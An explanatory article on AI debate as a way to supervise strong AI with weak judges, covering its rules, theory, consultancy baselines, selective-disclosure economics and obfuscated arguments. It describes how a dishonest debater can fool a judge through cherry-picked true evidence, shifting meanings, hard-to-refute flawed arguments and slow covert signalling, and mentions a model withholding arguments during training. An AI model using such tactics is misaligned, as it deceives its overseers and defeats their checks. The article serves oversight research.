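# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate: how a persuasive debater can win when the judge cannot check the counter-evidence

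## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and why it was expected to reward honesty

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which system earns the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later work starts from their version of the game.

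Debate is meant to address a problem with ordinary training on human feedback. A person scores a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This goes wrong once the rater can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. It also mentions an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip the raters were watching. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics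 on different subgroups and then analyse only the most surprising one, and even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner according to an instruction, such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one gains the other loses. The two are usually copies of one model, so that neither outclasses the other. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

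Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply in advance, so two debaters who share a reward could agree to tell consistent lies. Debate depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other's lies.

Their running example is choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Stopping as soon as the judge feels sure could be too early, because the judge may have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob's first move, then switched to Alaska after the passport objection.

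Alice and Bob never compare beaches or temperatures. Alice also never switches from Alaska to Hawaii. If she had done so on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her opening answer. All the statements and replies they could have made form a tree too large to show anyone, and the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games. A novice cannot evaluate that move, but can count the score at the end of one game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about the move.

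### Following one disagreement down

Many versions of debate build this narrowing into their rules. A debater supports a claim with several subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and that subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. Researchers call this recursion. Barnes and colleagues gave a small example about prime numbers. It has an honest debater, who defends the answer it believes is correct, and a dishonest debater, who defends an answer it believes is wrong.

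The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. To support its claim, the dishonest debater must split the range into parts and give a count for each, and the counts must add up to nine. Suppose it correctly counts four primes in the upper half (11, 13, 17 and 19). It must then claim five primes up to 10, where the honest debater says four. The next round covers only that claim, so the dishonest debater splits the lower half again and claims two primes from 6 to 10, where the honest debater says one. The judge can check those five numbers and see that only 7 is prime. The judge does not need to count all the primes up to 20, because the false total forced a false count at every level below it.

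The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, there are two primes in the range, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. Barnes and colleagues therefore allowed each debater to question an earlier copy of the other, which has no access to what has been said since. When asked what "between" means, the dishonest debater's copy has to commit to one reading, which makes either the count or the addition false.

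In real use, the subclaims would look less like arithmetic. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagined one debater submitting a large change to a piece of software while the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The programmer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single step that calls a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the software.

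Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan why the judge can draw a conclusion about the whole argument from one path through it. One debater has a tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other searches that tree for a faulty one. If the searcher picks its best target and the target turns out to be sound, the rest of the tree is probably sound as well. This holds only if the searcher is competent and is trying to win, so a transcript in which the searcher missed the obvious criticism is weak evidence. Barnes accordingly described debate as a source of training signal over many rounds, with no special reason to trust a single debate between untrained models.

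### The bet on refutation

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They presented this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and not in others. The intuition is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. The rules also favour the opponent, who can win by exposing one bad argument even if the other side has offered several.

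Irving and colleagues illustrated the point with a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to cover the first. Irving and colleagues played the game informally, without a formal test, and found lying extremely difficult. They granted that someone might accept this result for cats and dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions.

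Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised two questions about debate's central claim: whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues also worried about the judge's prior beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may need to refute it with premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues more bluntly that if a dishonest debater can always find one more convincing reply, a human judge cannot tell an honest outcome of the game from a dishonest one. Expecting debate to reward honesty therefore means assuming that convincing replies in defence of a lie run out, or at least become hard to find.

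### What "rewards honesty" means

A debater in this game is rewarded for winning, which it does by persuading the judge, and not for honesty itself. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) therefore proposes measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. If the most persuasive answer under the rules is also accurate, a debater that aims only to win will give it.

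The claim that debate rewards honesty is usually defined in terms of equilibrium. A pair of strategies is in (Nash) equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. A debate game rewards honesty if honest play wins in equilibrium, so that no dishonest answer would earn a debater more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a version suited to training, in which a set of rules succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be correct on almost all questions of the kind it trains on. The 2018 paper contains little of this analysis, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises it for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it.

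Even if the rules of debate make honesty the equilibrium strategy, a model trained through debate may not be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer would have to show that the model makes few errors at the game's equilibrium, that training came close to that equilibrium, that the error rate will stay low after deployment, and that a few errors would not cause a disaster in that setting. Only the first condition is about the game itself. Irving and colleagues described how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise it, so either can then win by starting to lie again. Buhl and colleagues worried that a model might avoid trying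 certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them.

Theorists split the guarantee into completeness, which means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win, and soundness, which means that a false claim loses against a competent opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both formally using two numbers, c above one half and s below it. Debater A argues that a claim is true, and debater B argues that it is false.

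- Completeness: if the claim is true and A plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and B plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a judge who accepts everything has perfect completeness and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness. When a debate has both, repeating it and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error. In the prime-counting game, c is 1 and s is 0, provided the honest debater always knows the right counts.

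### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason, drawn from complexity theory, to think that a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modeled the human judge as a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Complexity theorists conventionally treat problems that can be solved in polynomial time as feasible.

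Without debaters, the judge H can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater supplies a hint x, such as a proposed solution, H only has to check it, and the class becomes NP, the problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. This corresponds to training a single model on human ratings, where the person could not have produced the answer but can recognise a good one. With a second debater, the question is whether there is an x such that H still accepts for every reply y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", which, as far as anyone knows, lets H judge harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

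The 2018 paper's theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in the debate game gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it is a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating chain of choices. The debaters make the choices and the judge evaluates the end of the chain.

Counting primes shows how debate shifts work from the judge to the honest debater. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many primes there are among the numbers of up to 200 binary digits. There are 2^200 such numbers, but a debate that halves the disputed range each round reaches a single number after 200 rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test that one number for primality. The honest debater, however, must know in every round which half contains the false count. The best method that Irving and colleagues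 cite for exact counting takes roughly the square root of the size of the range, here about 2^100 steps, or 10^30, which is too many for any computer.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The assumption about computing power matters more than it may seem to, because a debater with unlimited power can always find the flaw in a false argument and point it out. With real models, an argument can have a flaw that the opponent cannot point to, as Barnes and colleagues found in 2020 when they described obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win.

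### Consultancy, the case without an opponent

Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with a setup that has no opponent. The standard comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a single model, the consultant, that tries to persuade the judge of an assigned answer. The judge can ask probing questions before deciding. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), experimenters in the original design assign the answers so that the consultant is right in half the cases.

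Researchers use consultancy as a simplified picture of training on human feedback, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in such use, one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Standard consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because the experimenters make half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. A judge who believes every consultant will therefore be right exactly half the time, however much the consultants know. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes debate look better by comparison. The post *Open consultancy* likens the standard version to a one-round debate with one side removed at random, and proposes letting the consultant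 choose which answer to defend. A judge who believes every consultant is then right as often as the consultants choose correctly, which may be very often if the model is knowledgeable and mostly honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise avoids forcing the consultant to argue for a falsehood, so that the difference between consultancy and debate is the absence of a critic. Open consultancy measures how well a judge does with a model as it now behaves, while the standard version measures how well the judge would do if the model argued for the wrong answer half the time.

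## One-sided evidence: how true statements can mislead a judge

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false. It presents the true or plausible evidence for its answer and leaves out the evidence against it. In consultancy, there is no opponent to present the missing evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the 2023 experiments with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

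A company arguing that its drug works gives a regulator one-sided evidence if it shows three trials that went well and omits seven that did not. The three reports can be accurate, clear and short, so a regulator who checks them will find nothing wrong. The company could mislead the regulator in other ways. It would be lying if it invented a successful trial. It would be framing if it reported every trial but said that the drug "halves the risk" when the risk fell from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. It could hand over more pages than the regulator can weigh, whether or not it had selected them. Or it could offer a long statistical derivation with a mistake that neither the company nor its critics can locate, which would be an obfuscated argument.

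These tactics can be combined. *Lying with Truths* (2026), by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes AI agents that select true fragments and put them in an order that leads readers to believe something false.

### Three findings out of ten

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and ten independent findings bear on it. Each has a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. An advocate who has seen all ten shows the judge three favourable ones.

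A judge who treats the three as a random sample reasons that each is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true. Together they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds started even, so they are now 8 to 1, and the judge believes the claim with probability 8/9, or about 89%.

A second judge knows that the advocate picked three findings from ten and had room to show only three. This judge has learned only that at least three of the ten were favourable, which happens 99.7% of the time if the claim is true and 70.1% of the time if it is false. The judge's belief in the claim should therefore be 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.701), or about 59%.

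The second judge could make this correction only by knowing that there were ten findings. With other totals, the same three favourable findings support quite different beliefs:

| Findings that exist | Correct belief after seeing three favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 50% |

A judge who does not know how many findings exist cannot tell which row applies. The judge could guess the total, but the answer would depend mostly on that guess. Li and colleagues' AI research agent, which analyses only its most surprising statistic, puts its reader in this position.

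### Why hiding evidence can backfire

Economists have studied selective disclosure since around 1980, and their first result was surprisingly optimistic. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. The salesman may conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

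Economists call this reasoning unravelling. Suppose now that the advocate may show as many of the ten findings as it likes. If all ten are favourable, it shows all ten. A judge who sees only nine will then conclude that the tenth is unfavourable, since the advocate would otherwise have shown it. An advocate with nine favourable findings therefore gains nothing by showing only eight, and the same argument applies to every smaller number. A judge who sees three favourable findings concludes that the other seven are unfavourable. The judge's odds on the claim become 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

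Milgrom's own proof uses averages. The salesman can always disclose everything, so his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. The buyer understands how the salesman behaves, so the buyer's estimates must be right on average. If they are never too low and are right on average, they cannot be too high either. Milgrom credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, whose paper on warranties and disclosure appeared in 1981.

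Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the hidden ones are no better than the worst item shown. The judge who reaches 59% is in the same position. Each finding in the example is either favourable or not, and the three shown are all favourable, so this assumption rules nothing out. The judge learns only that at least three findings were favourable.

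Milgrom pointed out that the full-disclosure result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong assumption. A judge who does not know what evidence exists cannot verify this. If an advocate shows three findings and stops, the judge cannot tell whether it is hiding seven bad ones or has nothing else. The sceptical inference that forced disclosure no longer works, because it would also punish an honest advocate who had only three findings. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify how many pieces of data the salesman has, but did not pursue it.

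Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, summarise a 1994 paper by Shin that models two opposed parties, each of which receives any given piece of evidence only with some probability. Each party may withhold evidence but not falsify it. Shin found an equilibrium in which each party reports only the evidence that favours its own side.

### What a second party adds

An opponent seems the natural remedy, since it has an incentive to show the judge what the advocate leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. The buyer in Milgrom's first model meets these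 conditions and so doesn't need a second salesman. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

The central point, as Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, is that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. A zero-sum debate seems to meet this condition, because one debater always gains when the judge learns the right answer, but that debater must also have the evidence and be able to show it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) identifies conditions under which costly disclosure makes each party reveal less when it expects the other to reveal more. In that case, adding a party can leave the decision-maker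 worse off.

Glazer and Rubinstein measured how much an opponent helps when the listener knows what evidence exists but has no time to hear it all. In their 2001 model, five aspects of a question each favour one of two answers, which gives 32 possible situations. The right answer is the one most aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, and each may cite only aspects that really favour its own side. The listener hears two arguments in total.

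Suppose only one debater speaks and wins by citing any two favourable aspects. The listener then decides wrongly in ten of the 32 situations, namely those where exactly two aspects favour the speaker. The listener can reduce these errors by requiring both aspects to come from the first three or both from the last two. A speaker with three favourable aspects can always meet this requirement. A speaker with only two can meet it in four situations, so the errors fall from ten to four without any opponent.

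In this model, adding a second debater reduces errors only if that debater can respond to what the first chose to say. If one speaks and the other replies, the best possible rule gives three errors, one fewer than with a single speaker. If they speak simultaneously, with one argument each, the best rule gives five, which is worse than with a single speaker.

Under the best rule for replies, whether a counterargument succeeds depends on the argument it answers, even though all five aspects carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar pattern when they questioned students at Tel Aviv University. They asked the students to imagine a debate over which of two television channels was better, in which an expert had written one report for each weekday. The opponent cited Tuesday's report, and the student could answer with either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students thought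 Wednesday's was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that skipping Wednesday sounds like an admission that Wednesday's report favored the opponent's channel. Listeners can infer this only because they know that a report for Wednesday exists.

In both Milgrom's model and the five-aspect debate, speakers cannot lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, dropped that restriction and gave the listener a limited ability to check claims. In one example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the former bosses. The applicant's performance in each job is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says and checks one job decides wrongly a quarter of the time. An employer who lets the applicant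 choose the reference, but requires a score of at least two thirds, decides wrongly only a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better.

Letting the applicant pick the evidence therefore helps this employer, who knows that there are two jobs and can set the standard accordingly, but some error is still unavoidable. Suppose instead that each job went either well or badly, and that the employer wants only applicants who did well in both. If the employer accepts an applicant who did well in both after checking the first job, then someone who did well only in that job can make the same claims and be accepted too. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision must add up to at least one across three applicants: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second.

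### When an opponent cures the problem

Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper also mentions a debate that produces no errors. The first debater names three of the five aspects and claims that all of them favour its side. The second debater wins if it can show that one of the three does not, so the listener looks at only one piece of evidence. If the first debater is right, it can name three aspects that do favour its side and cannot lose. Otherwise at most two aspects favour its side, so at least one of its three claims must be false, and the second debater exposes it.

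This works because of two assumptions in the model. The second debater knows all five aspects, so it can find the false one, and it can prove its point to the listener. Likewise, an opponent can correct one-sided evidence only if it can find the missing evidence and the judge can check it. When both conditions hold, the judge does not have to know how much evidence exists, because it can check an omitted finding without surveying everything that might bear on the case, as it would have to do to confirm that the case is complete.

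Suppose three of the drug company's ten trials went well and seven went badly. The company shows the regulator only the three good ones. The regulator doesn't know how many trials there were, so it takes these at face value and becomes 89% confident that the drug works. If the opponent finds the seven bad trials and the regulator can confirm them in a public register, the odds that the drug works fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

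Suppose the bad trials are in the company's private files. The opponent may be sure the drug does not work, but it has no trial to point to, and the regulator stays at 89%. Finding some of the bad trials helps only partly, since one lowers the regulator's belief to 80% and three lower it to 50%. An opponent who finds nothing can even do harm. If the regulator knew there were ten trials and wrongly thought the opponent had seen them all, it would infer from the opponent's silence that all ten went well, which would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the drug.

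Suppose instead that the opponent has found all seven trials but the regulator cannot check them. The company replies that the opponent made them up. An opponent arguing against a drug that works could describe seven invented failures just as convincingly, so the regulator has no reason to change its estimate from 89%. If the regulator believed the opponent without checking, a dishonest opponent could defeat any good drug by inventing failed trials.

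False evidence must also have some chance of failing the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes this precise with the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that may contain conflicts. If the schedule has to meet a hundred requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with a probability of at least 1 in 100. A pass is therefore some evidence, though possibly very little. A request for clarification does not count as evidence, because a false claim might always pass it. People also make mistakes when they check, and the paper's guarantees hold only if the error rate has a known upper limit.

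However, not every claim has to be checkable. Glazer and Rubinstein summarise a 1995 result by Lipman and Seppi that when debaters can present evidence to refute each other, "little provability" is enough for an equilibrium in which the listener believes one party unless the other refutes it. The provable part must still include whatever would refute the false claim.

### Choosing among true arguments when the verdict is right

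Finding and checking the missing evidence protects the verdict, but a judge may also draw other conclusions from a debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied what a debater can do with its remaining choices when its reports must be accurate and the verdict must be correct. All three work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

They give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can select evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which was not being debated. The opponent has little reason to object, because its reward depends only on the verdict about safety.

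In Holland and colleagues' model, a debater has a task objective, which is to win, and a latent objective, which is some other effect its messages are chosen to have. It picks the strategy that best serves the two objectives together, among those that keep its chance of winning above a set level. Holland and colleagues defined the latent objective as how many bits of information the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden yes-or-no hypothesis, Q.

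Correct answers can carry information about a hypothesis Q even when nobody intends it. Suppose a program searches a long list and reports the first marked entry it finds, and Q determines which half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. Every answer is correct, but three times out of four the reported entry comes from the half with more, so an observer learns something about Q. A program that could choose where to look first could send a stronger signal without ever giving a wrong answer.

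Holland and colleagues then analysed the debate rules that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. The debaters disagree about the outcome of a long computation. Some of its steps query a human-judgment oracle, a formal stand-in for the judge that answers simple questions. In each round, debater A reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. If debater B accepts the report, the debaters draw the bit at random with that probability. If B challenges it, the judge samples that step to check whether A's number is far off. The rules have to allow small errors because both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples.

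A biased debater can exploit this tolerance by estimating each probability honestly, then adding a small amount Δ if Q is true or subtracting Δ if Q is false. The tolerance depends on a number d, which is at least 150 and is larger when the computation's result is more sensitive to errors in single steps. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the true probability that the computation gives the debater's answer.

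Each biased bit reveals very little about Q, but the bits add up. Over T rounds, the information revealed by the judge's view grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about Q. (The paper's discussion gives the rate as ΔT, but the theorem and its proof use Δ²T.) Even in the most favourable case for the debater, where d is 150, the tolerated bias is below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million one-bit rounds. The theorem therefore describes information leaking slowly over a very long computation. A single well-chosen piece of evidence about the bridge could reveal much more, but the theorem does not cover debates in ordinary language.

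The theorem also measures how much the judge learns, not whether the judge is misled. The biased debater signals the actual value of Q, so anything the judge learns from the signal is true. In a footnote, Holland and colleagues mention a variant where the debater pushes the judge's belief towards a target it chooses. That would be closer to misleading with true evidence, but they prove nothing about it. They cite *Lying with Truths* to illustrate that language models can manipulate beliefs without relying on direct falsehoods.

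As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let debater B challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. B can claim that A's reports over the last W rounds have drifted in one direction. The judge then samples all W steps and averages A's errors. An honest debater's sampling errors mostly cancel out, but a steady bias remains. They proved that, when the claim being debated is true, an unbiased debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5, while one with a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more wins with a probability of at most 1/150.

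A smaller bias can still go undetected. The new check is guaranteed to catch every bias that the original rules were sure to tolerate only if the window is longer than 256 rounds. The check also detects only drift in one direction, so a debater could evade it by shifting its reports up in one round and down in the next, in a pattern that depends on Q. Holland and colleagues therefore claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep the debate from revealing other information. A longer window catches smaller biases but gives the judge more work. If the window covered the whole debate, a steady bias could reveal very little, but a challenge would require the judge to sample every step of a computation that the debate was supposed to save the judge from checking.

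## What an obfuscated argument is and how one is built

An opponent can counter one-sided evidence by finding what the advocate left out and showing it to a judge who can check it. This doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, because neither debater can say which step is wrong, even though both know that the conclusion is false and can inspect every part of the argument. Irving and others had already worried that perfect play in a debate might take more computation than any debater has. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano added a new observation from debates between people in ordinary language. They reported that a dishonest debater could often build such an argument on purpose, and that they had no fix for it.

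### Debates about physics at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI had been running debates between people since 2019. Two debaters who understood physics well argued about a physics problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a judge who knew little physics had to choose between the two answers. The gap in knowledge between debaters and judge represented the gap between a very capable AI model and the person supervising it.

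The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that the debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that had no single decisive argument for the right answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why.

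Suitable judges were also hard to find. Many of the online workers the team hired were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano wrote a short screening test. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Early debates did not work reliably even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

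The team then stopped collecting statistics and mostly debated among themselves. They looked for tricks that let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to block each one. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this. This method is good for finding ways debate can fail, but it gives little idea of how often they would occur.

### Earlier tricks and their repairs

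In the first debates, the two sides exchanged short free-text statements, and dishonest debaters evaded questions. For example, one honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters often repeated their most compelling points.

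The team responded by structuring the debate into rounds, where each new round examines one disputed claim from the previous round, as in the prime-counting debate. In each round, a debater supports its position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters.

A dishonest debater could still make claims that were all true but together suggested something false. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and each claim was sound. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer that round's claims support. In what they call meta-debate, the honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain why the implication is misleading.

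Shifts in a claim's meaning were harder to deal with, and the structured rounds made the problem worse because the judge saw each claim with little context. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but words X ambiguously. The weak reading of X is true but does not imply Y, while the strong reading implies Y but is false. The debater can use the weak reading when the opponent disputes X and the strong reading when the opponent disputes the implication.

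This happened in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not increase, so the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not change. The honest debater had trouble explaining this in 250 characters to a judge with no background in physics.

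Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, the rule from the prime-counting example that lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy does not know which claim is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the convenient reading. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater disputes the step from displacement to spilling, and if it says the term includes the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People cannot copy themselves, so when such an answer surprised the other side, human debaters went back to an earlier round and replayed the debate.

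In the analogy with complexity theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also worried that the rule could make training unstable. It rewards a debater for agreeing with other copies of itself while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy, and they suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

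Some dishonest debaters could also stall by returning to the same pointless question whenever they could choose the next topic. Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score each time it made that choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can take several deductions, reach the flaw, and still gain more points than it lost, but a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points without finding a flaw.

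To discourage overconfidence, Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best expected score when it states its real degree of belief. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewarded whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, it gains about 2 points and loses more than 10, on average.

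When one claim depended on another, a further rule had the debater state how likely the one was if the other was true. For example, an honest debater may know that A and B cannot both be true but not know which is false. It can say that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. Giving each claim a probability of 50% would not convey the conflict, since two unrelated claims could have the same probabilities.

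This last rule lets an honest debater say that it does not know where the error is, but does not help the debater find it. Cross-examination and payments for choosing the topic work only if the honest debater can tell which claim to dispute.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, according to which a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which should push the water further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

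The perpetual-motion argument is simpler and might have persuaded a judge anyway, but the judge would then have been comparing the overall strength of two large arguments. Barnes and colleagues doubted that judges could do this in fields they did not understand, so they wanted the result to depend on one very small claim.

They called this the long computation problem and gave a counting example that shows how a debater can exploit it. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater won because it knew the right count for every part of the range. Suppose instead that the range is very large. Both debaters know the exact total and can count small parts exactly, but they can only estimate the counts for medium-sized parts.

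The dishonest debater claims a total that is eight too high. It estimates the count in each half of the range, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to the false total. Each adjusted estimate is about four too high on average. The honest debater's own estimates aren't precise enough to detect an error that small, so it has to guess which half to dispute. The dishonest debater then does the same with that half.

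Suppose that ten halvings produce 1,024 ranges, each small enough to count exactly. If the estimates are good, only about eight of these ranges have a wrong count, so a debate that reaches a range by guesswork has less than a 1% chance of exposing an error. Each halving rules out about half of the remaining errors, so three halvings reduce eight errors to about one. The dishonest debater is fairly safe once the number of halvings is well above three.

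### The definition

In an obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three things are true of the argument:

- A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
- It is so large that a simple search through the steps is unlikely to find a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

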